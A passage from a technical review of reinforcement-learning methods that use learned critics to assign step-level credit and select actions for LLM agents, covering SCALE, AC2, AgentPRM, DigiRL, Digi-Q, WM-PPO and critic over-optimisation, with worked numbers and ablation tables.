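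On BFCL-v4, the reward is 0 or 1, so both heads estimate the same quantity, apart from any discounting. The success advantage can still help there if the heads make different errors or use different values of λ. In AppWorld, the reward is the fraction of tests passed, while the success head predicts whether all of them will pass.

### SCALE's ablations

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages, averaged over four attempts per task.

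| Variant | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No success head | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| Success head trained, but no success credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| One-step success credit | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| No return head | 29.75 | 20.18 |
| No reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Weight from Brier score only | 49.25 | 47.04 |
| Weight from explained variance only | 50.00 | 47.81 |
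| PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

One-step success credit scored 6.5 points lower than no success credit on BFCL-v4 and 12.8 points lower on AppWorld. The success head's predictions helped when GAE blended them with later predictions and the outcome, but they weren't good enough for training to rely on single differences between predictions.

Training the success head improved results by 3.0 and 4.1 points over the version without it, even when its predictions were not used to assign credit. The two heads share most of their network, so learning to predict success may have improved the return estimates.

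Not all of SCALE's gain over PPO comes from the success head. A variant without the head, and therefore without success credit or the reliability weight, still beat PPO by 7.0 points on BFCL-v4 and by 13.2 on AppWorld, more than half of SCALE's total gain on AppWorld. The step-level advantage may explain some of the remaining gap, since standard PPO for language models computes a separate advantage for each token.

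The collapse without the return head is also hard to interpret. With A^V removed, the reliability weight multiplies the entire learning signal, and that weight is close to zero when the success head is untrained. The policy might therefore have learned poorly because its updates were small, even if the success credit was sound.

The score differences between the reliability weights are too small to show with much confidence which weight works best. On BFCL-v4, the full weight beat the alternatives by 1.75 to 3.75 points. The scores are all multiples of 0.25, which fits one evaluation of 100 tasks with four attempts each. If those attempts were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about 3.5 points.

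### The two parts of the reliability weight

SCALE's weight is the product of two terms, each clipped to between 0 and 1:

- the Brier term, 1 − BS/[s(1 − s)], where BS is the critic's Brier score on the batch and s is the share of prefixes from successful attempts
- the explained variance, EV = 1 − Var(S − p)/Var(S), where S is the outcome and p the predicted probability

Liu and colleagues call these complementary. But S is always 0 or 1, so Var(S) is s(1 − s), and both terms have the same denominator. A mean squared error equals a variance plus the square of a mean, so BS = Var(S − p) + m², where m is the average of S − p. Before clipping, therefore,

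Brier term = EV − m²/[s(1 − s)]

The Brier term is the explained variance minus a penalty for the critic being too optimistic or pessimistic on average. If the critic's average prediction matches the success rate, m is zero and the weight is EV². Liu and colleagues give the relation between the Brier score and the variance in an appendix, and they do not claim that the product is the best rule.

With s = 0.5 and EV = 0.5, the weight is 0.25 if the average error m is 0, 0.23 if it is 0.1, and 0.07 if it is 0.3. Yet a constant offset has little effect on the credit. If every prediction is 0.1 too high, all the one-step differences are correct except the last, where the true outcome replaces the prediction.

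When m is close to zero, either term alone gives a weight of 0.5, while the product gives 0.25. The single-term variants therefore give success credit more weight than SCALE does, and SCALE's small advantage over them could come just from using less of it.

Both terms also measure predictions against single outcomes, which are partly luck, so even a perfect critic can get a low weight. Suppose the agent solves a task half the time, and the true success probabilities of the task's prefixes have a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome then has a variance of 0.25, of which the prefixes account for 0.04. A perfect critic would have an explained variance of 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 and a weight of 0.026. The critic in the earlier two-task example had a weight of 0.41, even though it gave every action within a task the same score.

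### Deciding when to use the critic

*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a PPO critic, always uses λ = 1, and chooses what to subtract from the outcome based on explained variance. If the explained variance is positive, it subtracts the critic's prediction. Otherwise it subtracts the group's average outcome, as GRPO does.

The threshold is zero because of how each baseline affects the variance of the credit. With the critic as the baseline, that variance is the variance of luck plus the variance of the critic's errors. With the group average, it is the variance of luck plus the variance of the true values across prefixes. The critic is therefore the better baseline if its errors vary less than the true values do, which is exactly when explained variance is positive. In the single-task example above, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 give an explained variance of (0.04 − 0.01)/0.25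 = 0.12, so the critic reduces noise. A standard deviation of 0.3 gives (0.04 − 0.09)/0.25 = −0.20, so the critic adds noise.

Pan and colleagues compute the explained variance separately for each task, using several attempts at it. This removes the problem with task difficulty, because a critic that always predicts the task's average success rate scores zero. However, each measurement is noisy because it uses only one group of attempts.

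On WebShop, their method's best success rate during training was 30.3%, compared with 25.2% for PPO and 14.3% for GRPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the rates were 60.4%, 31.4% and 15.6%. Each figure comes from 16 attempts at each of only 32 tasks, so the WebShop gap over PPO could be due to chance. Of the thresholds tested between −0.2 and 0.2, zero worked best, which supports the theory.

*T1* (2026), a system for training terminal agents, reduces the risk of a bad start by training the critic for one pass over about 15,000 tasks before changing the policy. The developers monitor the critic's explained variance because a negative value means that subtracting its prediction adds noise. They also use λ = 1.

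Positive explained variance justifies using the critic as a baseline but not lowering λ, because a lower λ relies on the critic to compare what different actions lead to. Testing the critic for that use requires comparing actions from the same prefix. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) compares such actions without a critic, by finding states that several attempts visited. It splits the variation in those attempts' returns into variation between different actions and variation within the same action, then gives step-level credit more weight when the variation between actions is relatively large.

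In the flight-change example, where the value is 0.42, the variance between actions is 0.3 × 0.42² + 0.7 × 0.18² = 0.076. The forbidden call always fails and the offer succeeds 60% of the time, so the variance within actions is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168. The choice of action therefore accounts for 31% of the total variance, which is a strong signal for a single step. If all attempts took the same action, there would be no actions to compare, and the method would assign credit to the whole attempt instead.

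### AC2

The actor–critic methods covered in the June 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* all use the critic only to reduce noise. By contrast, when the critic has been accurate on a problem, AC2 sets λ = 0 and updates the policy without any final reward. It sets λ = 1 for the other problems.

Wen and colleagues developed this method for mathematical proofs, where a solution can run to 50,000 tokens. The program cuts an earlier solution at a random point and samples 16 continuations from there. If the critic has passed its test on the problem, each continuation stops after 10,000 tokens and the critic scores the result. Each continuation's advantage is its score minus the group's average. In a group of three, for example, scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would give advantages of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. If the critic has not passed, the continuations run to the end and a judge's grades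 replace the critic's scores.

The critic passes on a problem when it meets three conditions:

- its average error over all problems in the last five training steps is below 0.20
- its error on this problem, when last measured, was below 0.18
- the policy has solved the problem correctly at least once

The error is the distance between the prediction for the cut solution and the average grade of its continuations. A quarter of the problems that pass still get full-length continuations, so the program can keep checking the critic against real grades.

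The same model serves as policy and critic. As the critic, it is prompted for a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the prompt includes a correct solution if one exists. It is trained with ordinary next-token cross-entropy on whichever of these eleven values is nearest the target, not with binary cross-entropy. Its most likely answer is used as the estimate, which may differ from the mean. For example, if the target is 0 for 60% of similar-looking prefixes and 1 for the rest, the most likely answer is 0, while a critic trained with binary cross-entropy would learn 0.4. Each target is an average over 16 continuations, which makes such extreme splits less common.

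Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 olympiad problems and tested it on 60 others. Another language model graded each proof from 0 to 7. GRPO's average score peaked at 18.5% of the available points after 120 training steps. AC2 passed that score after 90 steps, with 2.5 times less computation for writing solutions, and peaked at 20.6%. The computation figure excludes the critic's predictions, the grading and the weight updates, though it closely tracked total GPU time for AC2.

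A version of GRPO that also started from partial solutions, but always continued them to the end, performed much worse than AC2 with the same amount of computation. So AC2's gain does not come merely from training on the middle of solutions.

Several changes made AC2 worse:

- Without the test for each problem, the score fell from 13.6% at step 30 to 13.1% at step 40, when a comparable run with the test had reached 15.3%. Only 18% of the problems had passed at that point, so this variant was using the critic on many problems where it was still inaccurate.
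- With pieces of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.6%. This change also moved the points where solutions could be cut, so piece length may not be the only cause.
- Keeping only correct solutions to cut and continue helped early on but hurt later.

Another variant used one continuation per cut instead of a group of 16, and used the one-step difference, which is the score after the piece minus the score before it. It did about as well as the full method. This variant is attractive for agents because the program doesn't have to branch 16 ways from one prefix, though it would still have to restore the environment to its state at the cut.

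At step 80, Wen and colleagues compared the critic's scores with the grades of full continuations on 256 problems that had passed the test. A group's average score was off by 0.065. This understates the critic's error, because in 91 groups every continuation finished within 10,000 tokens and got a real grade instead of a critic score. In the 67 groups where the critic scored every continuation, the error was 0.106.

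The critic's predictions for the cut solutions were off by 0.211, above the 0.18 limit for a problem to pass. This may be partly because the cuts in this check fell at different points, but selection probably also contributes, since a problem passes on one good measurement and some good measurements are luck. Requiring two good measurements in a row would be stricter but would delay the savings.

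The correlation between AC2's advantages and those from the final grades was 0.39. Even a perfect critic would not reach 1, because it predicts the average result of a continuation, while each grade depends partly on luck. Some of AC2's advantages also contained real grades, which raises the correlation. This correlation is evidence for the critic, but it does not measure how accurately the critic ranks continuations.

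AC2 requires each problem to appear several times, first to measure the critic and later to use it. Wen and colleagues name this as its main limitation. An agent trained on a fixed set of tasks could meet this requirement, but not one that learns from a stream of new requests.

### Counting steps instead of predicting success

Step-level credit can also come from estimating how many steps remain until success, rather than the probability of success. *T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) credits an action for reducing this estimate. The labels come from successful attempts, where the label five steps before the end is 5. TabPFN, a pretrained regression model for small tables, predicts the remaining steps for a new prefix from 256 labelled examples, so no critic needs training. The method adds the credit to GRPO's score with a small weight.

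On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with T2SPO succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, although the GRPO figure comes from an earlier paper. On ALFWorld, the success rates were 83.6% for T2SPO and 77.6% for GRPO, and T2SPO's results varied by 6.4 points between runs.

The labels contain no information about failure. After the forbidden flight change, a prefix may closely resemble one from an efficient successful attempt, with only a confirmation left to write. The predicted distance would then fall, giving positive credit to the action that made the task fail, whereas a success probability would drop to zero. Zhang and colleagues tried adding failed attempts, labeled with the maximum number of steps. This raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's success on ALFWorld to 89.3% but lowered it slightly on WebShop, to 74.7%.

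### Sharing a step's credit among its tokens

A step's advantage applies to the whole action, but the policy writes the action token by token. SCALE, AC2 and T2SPO all give every token the full advantage of its step or piece. Although this looks crude, it is the exact update for treating the action as one choice. The probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

∇log π(a | h) = Σ ∇log π(yᵢ | h, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

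where yᵢ is the action's i-th token. Multiplying the left side by the advantage is the same as multiplying every term on the right by it. Only the tokens that the policy wrote count. Tool outputs and customer replies stay in the prefix but get no credit.

Dividing an action's advantage by its number of tokens would distort the update. An action of 300 tokens with an advantage of +0.3 would get 0.001 per token, while one of 50 tokens with an advantage of +0.2 would get 0.004. Training would push harder towards the worse action because it is shorter. SCALE's published loss avoids this within an attempt but divides by the attempt's total number of tokens. If the code follows the formula, training discourages the same actions less in a long failed attempt than in a short one. The critic's loss similarly gives less weight to the prefixes of long attempts.

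Giving every token full credit reinforces irrelevant words that happen to appear in a good action. Over many attempts, these effects cancel because the same words also appear in bad actions, but until then they add noise. A critic that scores every token could in principle separate the relevant words from the irrelevant ones. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) instead tries to distinguish tokens by adding a gate, derived from the model's attention, to its advantage estimates.

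Token-level credit also changes the meaning of λ. If λ = 0.95 applies at every token, the outcome's weight falls to 0.95³⁰⁰, or about two in ten million, over an action of 300 tokens. The credit then depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions a few words later. If the same λ applies once per step, the outcome still has a weight of 0.57 at the start of a twelve-step attempt. Values of λ therefore do not transfer from token-level methods to step-level ones.

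PPO's limit on policy change can likewise apply to each token or to the whole action. The standard loss applies the limit of 1.2 to each token separately. If each of 400 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, none comes near the limit, but the action as a whole becomes 1.001⁴⁰⁰ = 1.49 times as likely. T2SPO's PPO version instead applies the limit to the probability of the complete action, which is also the unit that receives credit. However, a long action can then reach the limit after very small changes to its tokens' probabilities.

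## Ranking, filtering and selecting actions by predicted success

Credit assignment changes the probability of an action the agent has already taken. A developer can also use a critic to compare several actions from the same prefix, then train the policy towards the highest-scoring one or have the agent take it. These comparisons depend only on the order of the scores, so a critic can be useful even if all its probabilities are too high.

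### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury trains the critic and the policy in turn. Each round has the following steps:

1. The current policy attempts the training tasks, several times each, so that some prefixes recur.
2. A program groups the recorded steps by prefix and action, then averages the outcomes of the attempts in each group.
3. The critic trains on these averages with binary cross-entropy.
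4. The policy writes pairs of new actions from the recorded prefixes. The critic scores both actions, and the policy trains to prefer the one with the higher score.
5. The new policy replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

Step 4 uses online direct preference optimisation (DPO). If a₁ is the action with the higher score, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(a₁ | h)/π_old(a₁ | h)] − β log [π(a₂ | h)/π_old(a₂ | h)])

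The loss falls as the policy makes a₁ more likely relative to a₂, compared with the previous round's policy, π_old. This step does not run the environment, so the policy can learn from unexecuted actions.

DPO approximates a more general objective of maximising the average Q minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_old. The exact solution multiplies each action's old probability by e^(Q/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. In the flight-change example, the old policy makes the offer 70% of the time, and Q is 0.6 for the offer and 0 for the forbidden call. The probability of the offer rises to 0.81 with β = 1 and to 0.98 with β = 0.2. DPO does not reproduce this exactly because it ignores how far apart the two Q values in a pair are, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 have the same effect on training as scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

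Choudhury keeps the new policy close to the previous round's policy rather than the original one, because the critic's labels come from the previous round's attempts. The critic's scores are less reliable for actions that the previous policy rarely took.

The method was tested on 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, with 3-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the critic. In a second test, the policy generated 16 candidate actions at every step and the critic picked one.

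| Policy | Success alone | Success with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76.1%, the highest of the off-the-shelf models that Choudhury ran with the same prompt as his agent. He also lists a published result of 91.7% for AdaPlanner, a prompting method that gets several attempts at each task. The final gain from selection, from 88.1% to 91.0%, is four tasks.

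After round 1, selecting actions with the same critic that had just trained the policy added 10.4 points, so policy training had left much of the critic's information unused. Two further tests of the first round support this. Success reached 82% when half of the training prefixes came from an expert's attempts, and 84% when a prompt encouraged the policy to explore different strategies during training. Both tests used the same critic, so the gains came from having it score better situations and actions.

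The loop clearly improved the policy, but the results do not show how much of the improvement required a critic. The main weakness is that Choudhury did not train an outcome-only baseline on the same attempts. Imitating the successful attempts, or training on all the attempts with GRPO, might also have raised success well above 64.9%. He argues that outcome-only training is impractical for long tasks with limited access to the environment, but does not test this. The amount of data is also unclear, because the paper gives 10,000 attempts per round when it describes the experiment and 70,000 when it repeats the results.

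### DigiRL

Averaging outcomes by prefix and action does not work well on live websites, where pages change and exact repeats are rare. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent that operates Android phones from screenshots. The agent follows instructions such as finding a product on a named shopping site, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judges whether it succeeded. The judge's success rates differed from human judgements by 2.8% on average.

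DigiRL has two value functions, both trained with binary cross-entropy on copied outcomes. The first reads only the instruction and predicts whether the agent will succeed. The second also reads the current state and predicts success from there. (The published loss lists the action as another input to the second function, but the advantage formula treats it as a state value.)

Each attempt is scored as R − V(instruction), using the instruction-level function, and training keeps the attempts with the highest scores. A success scores 0.9 on a task with a predicted success rate of 0.1, but only 0.1 on a task with a rate of 0.9. The policy therefore trains mostly on successes at tasks it usually fails.

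The step-level function then selects steps within those attempts. Let w = λ^(H−h) for step h of H. The step's score is

A = wR + (1 − wR) × (change in predicted success)

If the attempt fails, a step's score is the change in predicted success. If the attempt succeeds, the score is a weighted average of that change and 1, with the weight on 1 growing towards the end of the attempt. A step passes the filter if its score is above 1/H, the average rise per step when predicted success goes from 0 to 1 over H steps.

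The four-step attempt from the previous section shows the effect. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25:

| Step | Predicted success before | Score if the attempt succeeds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 (kept) | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 (kept) | 0.40 (kept) |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.00 (kept) | −0.70 |

The filter can drop a bad step from a successful attempt and keep a good step from a failed one. The policy is then trained to imitate only the remaining steps, with the loss −log π(a | h), so training never directly lowers the probability of a rejected action.

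The formula favours late steps in successful attempts. With H = 10 and λ = 0.5, each of the last four steps of a successful attempt would pass even if it had no effect on the chance of success. The critic has more influence over the early steps, where w is small.

In the main experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter agent started from about 500 recorded attempts and collected about 1,000 more. DigiRL succeeded on 71.9% of general tasks and 67.2% of shopping tasks. Filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates successful attempts without a critic, succeeded on 61.5% and 57.8%. Each figure is the average of two training runs tested on 96 instructions, so the differences between the methods are about two standard errors if the results are independent. When both methods used only recorded attempts, DigiRL scored 12 percentage points higher on general tasks and the two tied on shopping tasks.

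This comparison includes the kind of baseline that Choudhury's lacks, but it combines the effects of selecting attempts and selecting steps. Ablations on the shopping tasks partly separate these effects. Step-level advantages improved results by about 12%, and selecting attempts by instruction sped up learning by about 25%.

Cross-entropy also improved results by about 12% over squared error. This is better evidence for cross-entropy than the mathematics experiment, where the two losses performed almost equally. However, the ablation changed the loss of both value functions at once, so part of the gain may have come from choosing better attempts.

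### Digi-Q

DigiRL can accept or reject only the action that the agent took. To compare it with alternatives, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, train a critic that scores a screen and an action together. This critic uses squared error, not cross-entropy, and bootstrapped targets instead of final outcomes:

- The target for Q(h, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next screen.
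- The target for V(h) is the average Q of actions sampled from the policy.

This is called temporal-difference learning. It lets the critic combine parts of different attempts. An action that leads to a screen from which other attempts succeeded can get a high score even if the attempt it came from later failed.

Bai and colleagues use binary cross-entropy only in an earlier stage, when they fine-tune an off-the-shelf vision-language model to predict whether an action will noticeably change the screen. The labels are 1 for a large change and 0 otherwise, regardless of task success. Without this fine-tuning, the model's features contain little information about what an action will do, so a critic built on them may give every action on a screen nearly the same score. After fine-tuning, they freeze the model and train small value networks, with about 1% of the parameters, on its features.

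The training procedure samples 16 actions on each recorded screen. It trains the policy to imitate the action with the highest Q, but only if that Q exceeds V. In the flight-change example, if all 16 samples were the forbidden call, the best Q would be 0 and V would be 0.42, so the policy would imitate none of them.

Digi-Q used only recorded attempts, 1,008 on general tasks and 1,296 on shopping tasks. It succeeded on 71.2% of general test tasks and 58.0% of shopping test tasks. On recorded data, DigiRL succeeded on 59.0% and 47.6%, and filtered behaviour cloning on 54.5% and 43.8%. When DigiRL could collect new attempts, its rates in the same tests were 74.5% and 57.3%, close to Digi-Q's.

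The ablations on shopping tasks changed one part at a time:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full Digi-Q | 58.0% |
| Features from other image and text models | 47.6% |
| Final outcomes as critic targets | 37.5% |
| Features without fine-tuning | 31.9% |
| Same critic, ordinary policy-gradient update | 37.5% |
| Same critic, advantage-weighted imitation of recorded actions | 19.4% |
| Policy that collected the data | 25.0% |

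The last two training methods show that a good critic is not enough to improve the policy. Advantage-weighted imitation, which uses only the recorded action on each screen, made the policy worse. Digi-Q could choose better actions to imitate, though it moved only slightly further from the original policy, with a divergence of 3.28 per token compared with 2.84 for advantage-weighted imitation.

Digi-Q's result for final outcomes seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who found that final outcomes were better training targets than bootstrapped values. Their critic mainly estimated a baseline for new attempts at mathematics problems, while Digi-Q's has to compare many untried actions using about a thousand old attempts. Noise in a single outcome therefore matters more for Digi-Q, and combining information from several attempts is more useful. Both experiments used squared error, so neither shows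 how a cross-entropy critic would compare.

Digi-Q's success rate rose with each increase in the number of candidate actions, from 1 to 4, 8 and 16. More candidates make it more likely that at least one is good. If the policy produces a good action 10% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is 34% with four samples and 81% with 16.

Scoring more candidates also makes it more likely that the critic will overestimate at least one of them. Suppose 16 actions are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.18 on average, so the chosen action's value will appear to be clearly above V even though it is not.

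### Choosing actions at run time

A critic can also choose actions for an agent whose policy stays fixed. This is useful when developers can only access a model through an API and so cannot train its weights.

*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree search to collect labels. The search tries five actions at each state it expands and estimates their values by running the agent to the end of the task. Each step on the best path found then gives a training pair, made up of the action on the path and the alternative with the lowest estimated value. A separate 1.3-billion-parameter model, the critic, is trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. Its score for an action is β times the change in the action's log-probability from before training. Because the critic is trained on preferences rather than with cross-entropy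 on outcomes, its scores are not probabilities of success.

At run time, the agent writes five candidate actions and takes the one with the highest score. These are the average rewards on 100 WebShop tasks and 100 HotPotQA questions, which require information from several Wikipedia articles:

| Agent | WebShop alone | WebShop with critic | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
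| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The critic was trained only on attempts by Phi-3-mini, but it also improved stronger agents, though most of them gained less. This is possible because the better of two actions can be the same for many policies, even though a stronger agent is more likely to succeed after either one.

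With Phi-3-mini on WebShop, the critic also beat the 0.50 scored by running five complete attempts and keeping the one with the highest true reward. Choosing at every step can prevent an early mistake from ruining the whole attempt. On HotPotQA, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.35 and 0.34.

The critic ordered 83% of held-out pairs correctly on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA. These figures are not comparable with the PPO critic's 57% on ALFWorld, because Zhai and colleagues paired an action from the best path with the worst-scoring alternative, and such pairs are much easier to order than two random samples from the policy.

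On WebShop, the average reward rose from 0.30 with one candidate to 0.50 with three and 0.61 with five, but only to 0.63 with seven. With five candidates per step, the agent writes 60 actions in a 12-step attempt and executes 12 of them. Tree search during data collection requires returning to earlier states, but the agent does not need to undo anything at run time.

*Best-of-Q* (2026) uses a similar selection rule for web agents that use images. A small network takes frozen features of the state and of three candidate actions as input and predicts the future reward of each action. The agent then takes the highest-scoring action.

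### Voting and untrained judges

The simplest alternative to a critic is a majority vote, in which the agent takes the action it proposed most often. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 20 hardly helped on WebArena-Lite. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20. The likely reason is that votes split among differently worded actions with the same meaning. Voting also cannot select a good action that the policy rarely proposes.

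*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) asks a general model to choose the action instead of learning an action value. In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability that each action is the right decision, and they mark each proposed tap on a separate copy of the screenshot. The agent keeps its default action unless that action scores below a threshold and another candidate beats it by a set margin.

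Across six sets of recorded phone, web and desktop tasks, this rule raised the share of correct steps for a 3-billion-parameter agent from 60.7% to 65.4%. Majority voting reached 61.5%, and a critic trained on interface actions reached 61.9%. The agent kept most of its default choices, which limits the effect of small scoring errors. A developer could apply the same rule to a critic that predicts task success, although the thresholds would need to be retuned.

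The probability that an action is right differs from the probability that the task will eventually succeed. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a fixed model score each step of an agent's completed attempts and added the scores to GRPO's advantages. On ALFWorld, the trained agent succeeded 82.9% of the time when the scoring model was asked whether the action had helped, 69.3% when it was asked whether the task would succeed, and 72.8% with GRPO alone. On WebShop, the corresponding rates were 71.4%, 68.3% and 56.8%.

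The judge saw the whole attempt, which largely reveals the outcome, so a question about task success has the same answer at every step. When it saw only the prefix, the two questions worked about equally well. A critic that predicts success should therefore not see the rest of an attempt when it scores a step.

### Predicting what each action would do

A world model predicts the environment's response to an action, which lets a critic that scores only prefixes compare actions the agent has not taken. WM-PPO, the training method in Gao and colleagues' November 2026 paper, combines a world model with a standard PPO critic trained with squared error on returns.

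Before developing the method, Gao and colleagues tested whether predicted environment responses were good enough for choosing actions. On ALFWorld, choosing among four actions by the critic's value of the predicted next state gave 66.4% success, compared with 70.4% using the real next state and 56.9% using a majority vote. The world model correctly predicted nearly all observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects, since the contents of a closed cabinet, for example, can't be predicted from earlier observations.

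Training the policy on these choices from 500 recorded games, without task reward, raised its success rate when acting alone from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training it on majority votes among its own choices in the same data left the rate at 56.9%, so the policy had learned something from the critic and world model that it could not learn from those votes.

In the full method, each training round has the following steps:

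1. The agent attempts 64 tasks. At every step, it writes four actions and executes the first.
2. The world model predicts the environment's response to each distinct action, and the critic scores the resulting prefix.
3. The samples that match the best action get a positive advantage and the others a negative one. If only one of the four is best, the advantages are +0.75 and three times −0.25.
4. The average of the four scores becomes an extra target for the critic at the current prefix, alongside the observed returns.
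5. The agent returns to three random steps of each attempt, tries a different action if it can find one, and continues to the end. The outcomes show whether the critic's earlier preferences were right.
6. The policy, critic and world model all train on the new data.

The fifth step determines how much weight the comparisons get. Gao and colleagues sort them into three groups by the gap between the scores. For each group, g is the average difference in real outcome between the preferred action and the other one. With n pairs from the previous four rounds, the weight is

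n/(n + 40) × g/0.05, limited to between 0 and 1

and it is zero if n is below 20. For example, suppose that in 100 pairs the preferred action alone succeeds 12 times and the other action alone succeeds 8 times. Then g is 0.04 and the weight is 0.57. The weight therefore depends directly on whether following the critic's preference raises success.

The main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a harder text game in which the agent performs elementary science experiments. The figures are averages over three training runs.

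| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| Without the extra critic target | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Also with a learned Q in place of the world model | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| Real branches only, no comparisons | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| PPO, 160 attempts per round | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO, 256 attempts per round | 83.1% | 43.8% |

WM-PPO and PPO with 160 attempts used a similar number of steps chosen by the agent, but WM-PPO also replays earlier actions to return to a branching point. If those replays count, WM-PPO's use of the environment is closer to that of PPO with 256 attempts, which it beats by 4.4 points on ALFWorld and 9.1 on ScienceWorld. WM-PPO also used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO with 160 attempts. On ALFWorld, three improved versions of PPO reached 85.8–87.2% in single runs without a world model, so the stronger evidence for WM-PPO comes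 from ScienceWorld.

A learned Q can score untried actions without predicting the environment's response. Replacing the world model with a learned Q lowered success by 4.0 points on ALFWorld and 1.1 on ScienceWorld, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The world model did rank actions better. Among the ScienceWorld pairs with the largest score gaps, it ranked the successful action higher 85% of the time, compared with 76% for the learned Q. This may be because the world model can learn from every environment response, including those in failed attempts, while Q learns only from returns.

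The clearest comparisons involve choices that the agent cannot reverse. One ScienceWorld task asks the agent to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. If the agent focuses on air, the game continues, but air cannot go into the box. The critics scored the predicted state between 0.03 and 0.34 if the agent focused on air, and between 0.54 and 0.80 if it went to the hallway. None of 24 real continuations succeeded after the agent focused on air, while 19 of 24 succeeded after it went to the hallway.

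WM-PPO predicts only the most likely response to each action, so the critic's scores can be inaccurate when the environment is uncertain. In the airline desk example, it would predict that the customer accepts the offer and score the action 0.7, but the 25% chance that the customer hesitates lowers the true average to 0.6. Sampling several responses and averaging their scores would reduce this error but require more computation.

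### When to use each method

If the agent can take only one action from each state and cannot undo it, as on a live website or with a real customer, step-level credit is the natural method to try first. SCALE (Liu et al.) needs predictions only for the prefixes that the agent reached. DigiRL's filter works with the same predictions and is simpler to train, but it discards the information in rejected steps. Both methods need enough varied attempts to separate the effect of an action from luck.

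When the policy can propose several actions but the environment can execute only one, the critic has to score each action before seeing its result. AgentPRM and Digi-Q both train a policy from such scores. AgentPRM needs recurring prefixes to get less noisy labels, while Digi-Q can combine old attempts that do not repeat exactly. Both depend on the critic being able to distinguish untried actions, so a developer should first test how well it ranks the actions the policy proposes.

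If the environment can restart from a saved state, the developer can execute each candidate action and score the real prefix that results. This avoids errors from a world model and requires only a prefix critic. The developer could also measure outcomes directly, but this takes many continuations per action, so a critic can still save many runs. Xi and colleagues' beam search also relies on copies of the environment's state at run time, because it continues several partial attempts at once. A world model makes more sense when executing actions is slow or expensive and their effects are easy to predict.

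Run-time selection is suitable when the model is fixed or when one wrong action would do serious harm. Before a purchase or a cancellation, generating and checking five candidates may justify the extra tokens even if the policy is already good. The critic must then score the proposed action or its predicted result, because a score after the purchase comes too late. For routine actions, training is usually a better use of compute if the policy will be used many times, because training isn't repeated at every step. Choudhury's results also suggest that selection helps less as training improves the policy, with a gain of 10.4 points after the first round and 2.9 after the third.

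## Failures under new policies, new tasks and flawed success checks

A critic's training data comes from a particular policy, set of tasks and success check. If the policy or tasks change, the critic's scores can become wrong. If the check makes mistakes, the critic learns to predict those mistakes too.

### Over-optimisation

As the policy improves, an old critic's predictions go out of date. This does little harm to the choice between actions if their values all rise by similar amounts. The greater danger is that training steers the policy towards actions the critic overrates.

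Suppose the old policy takes action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time. A succeeds 80% of the time and B only 10%, but the critic has little data on B and scores it 0.95. The formula from the previous section multiplies each action's old probability by e^(Q/β), where a smaller β allows a larger change in the policy:

| | Share of B | Critic's average score | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
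| Before training | 1% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.05 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.02 | 95% | 0.94 | 0.14 |

The critic's score rises while real success falls. More data makes this less likely. The chance that no training attempt takes B is 37% if 100 attempts pass through the prefix, and about 0.1% if 700 do.

Choudhury observed the same pattern on ALFWorld with a cross-entropy critic fitted to 10,000 attempts. After 400 steps of policy training, the policy's actual success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the critic's average score on validation data kept rising. If he measured this on the 134 test tasks used for his main results, the drop is about 16 tasks.

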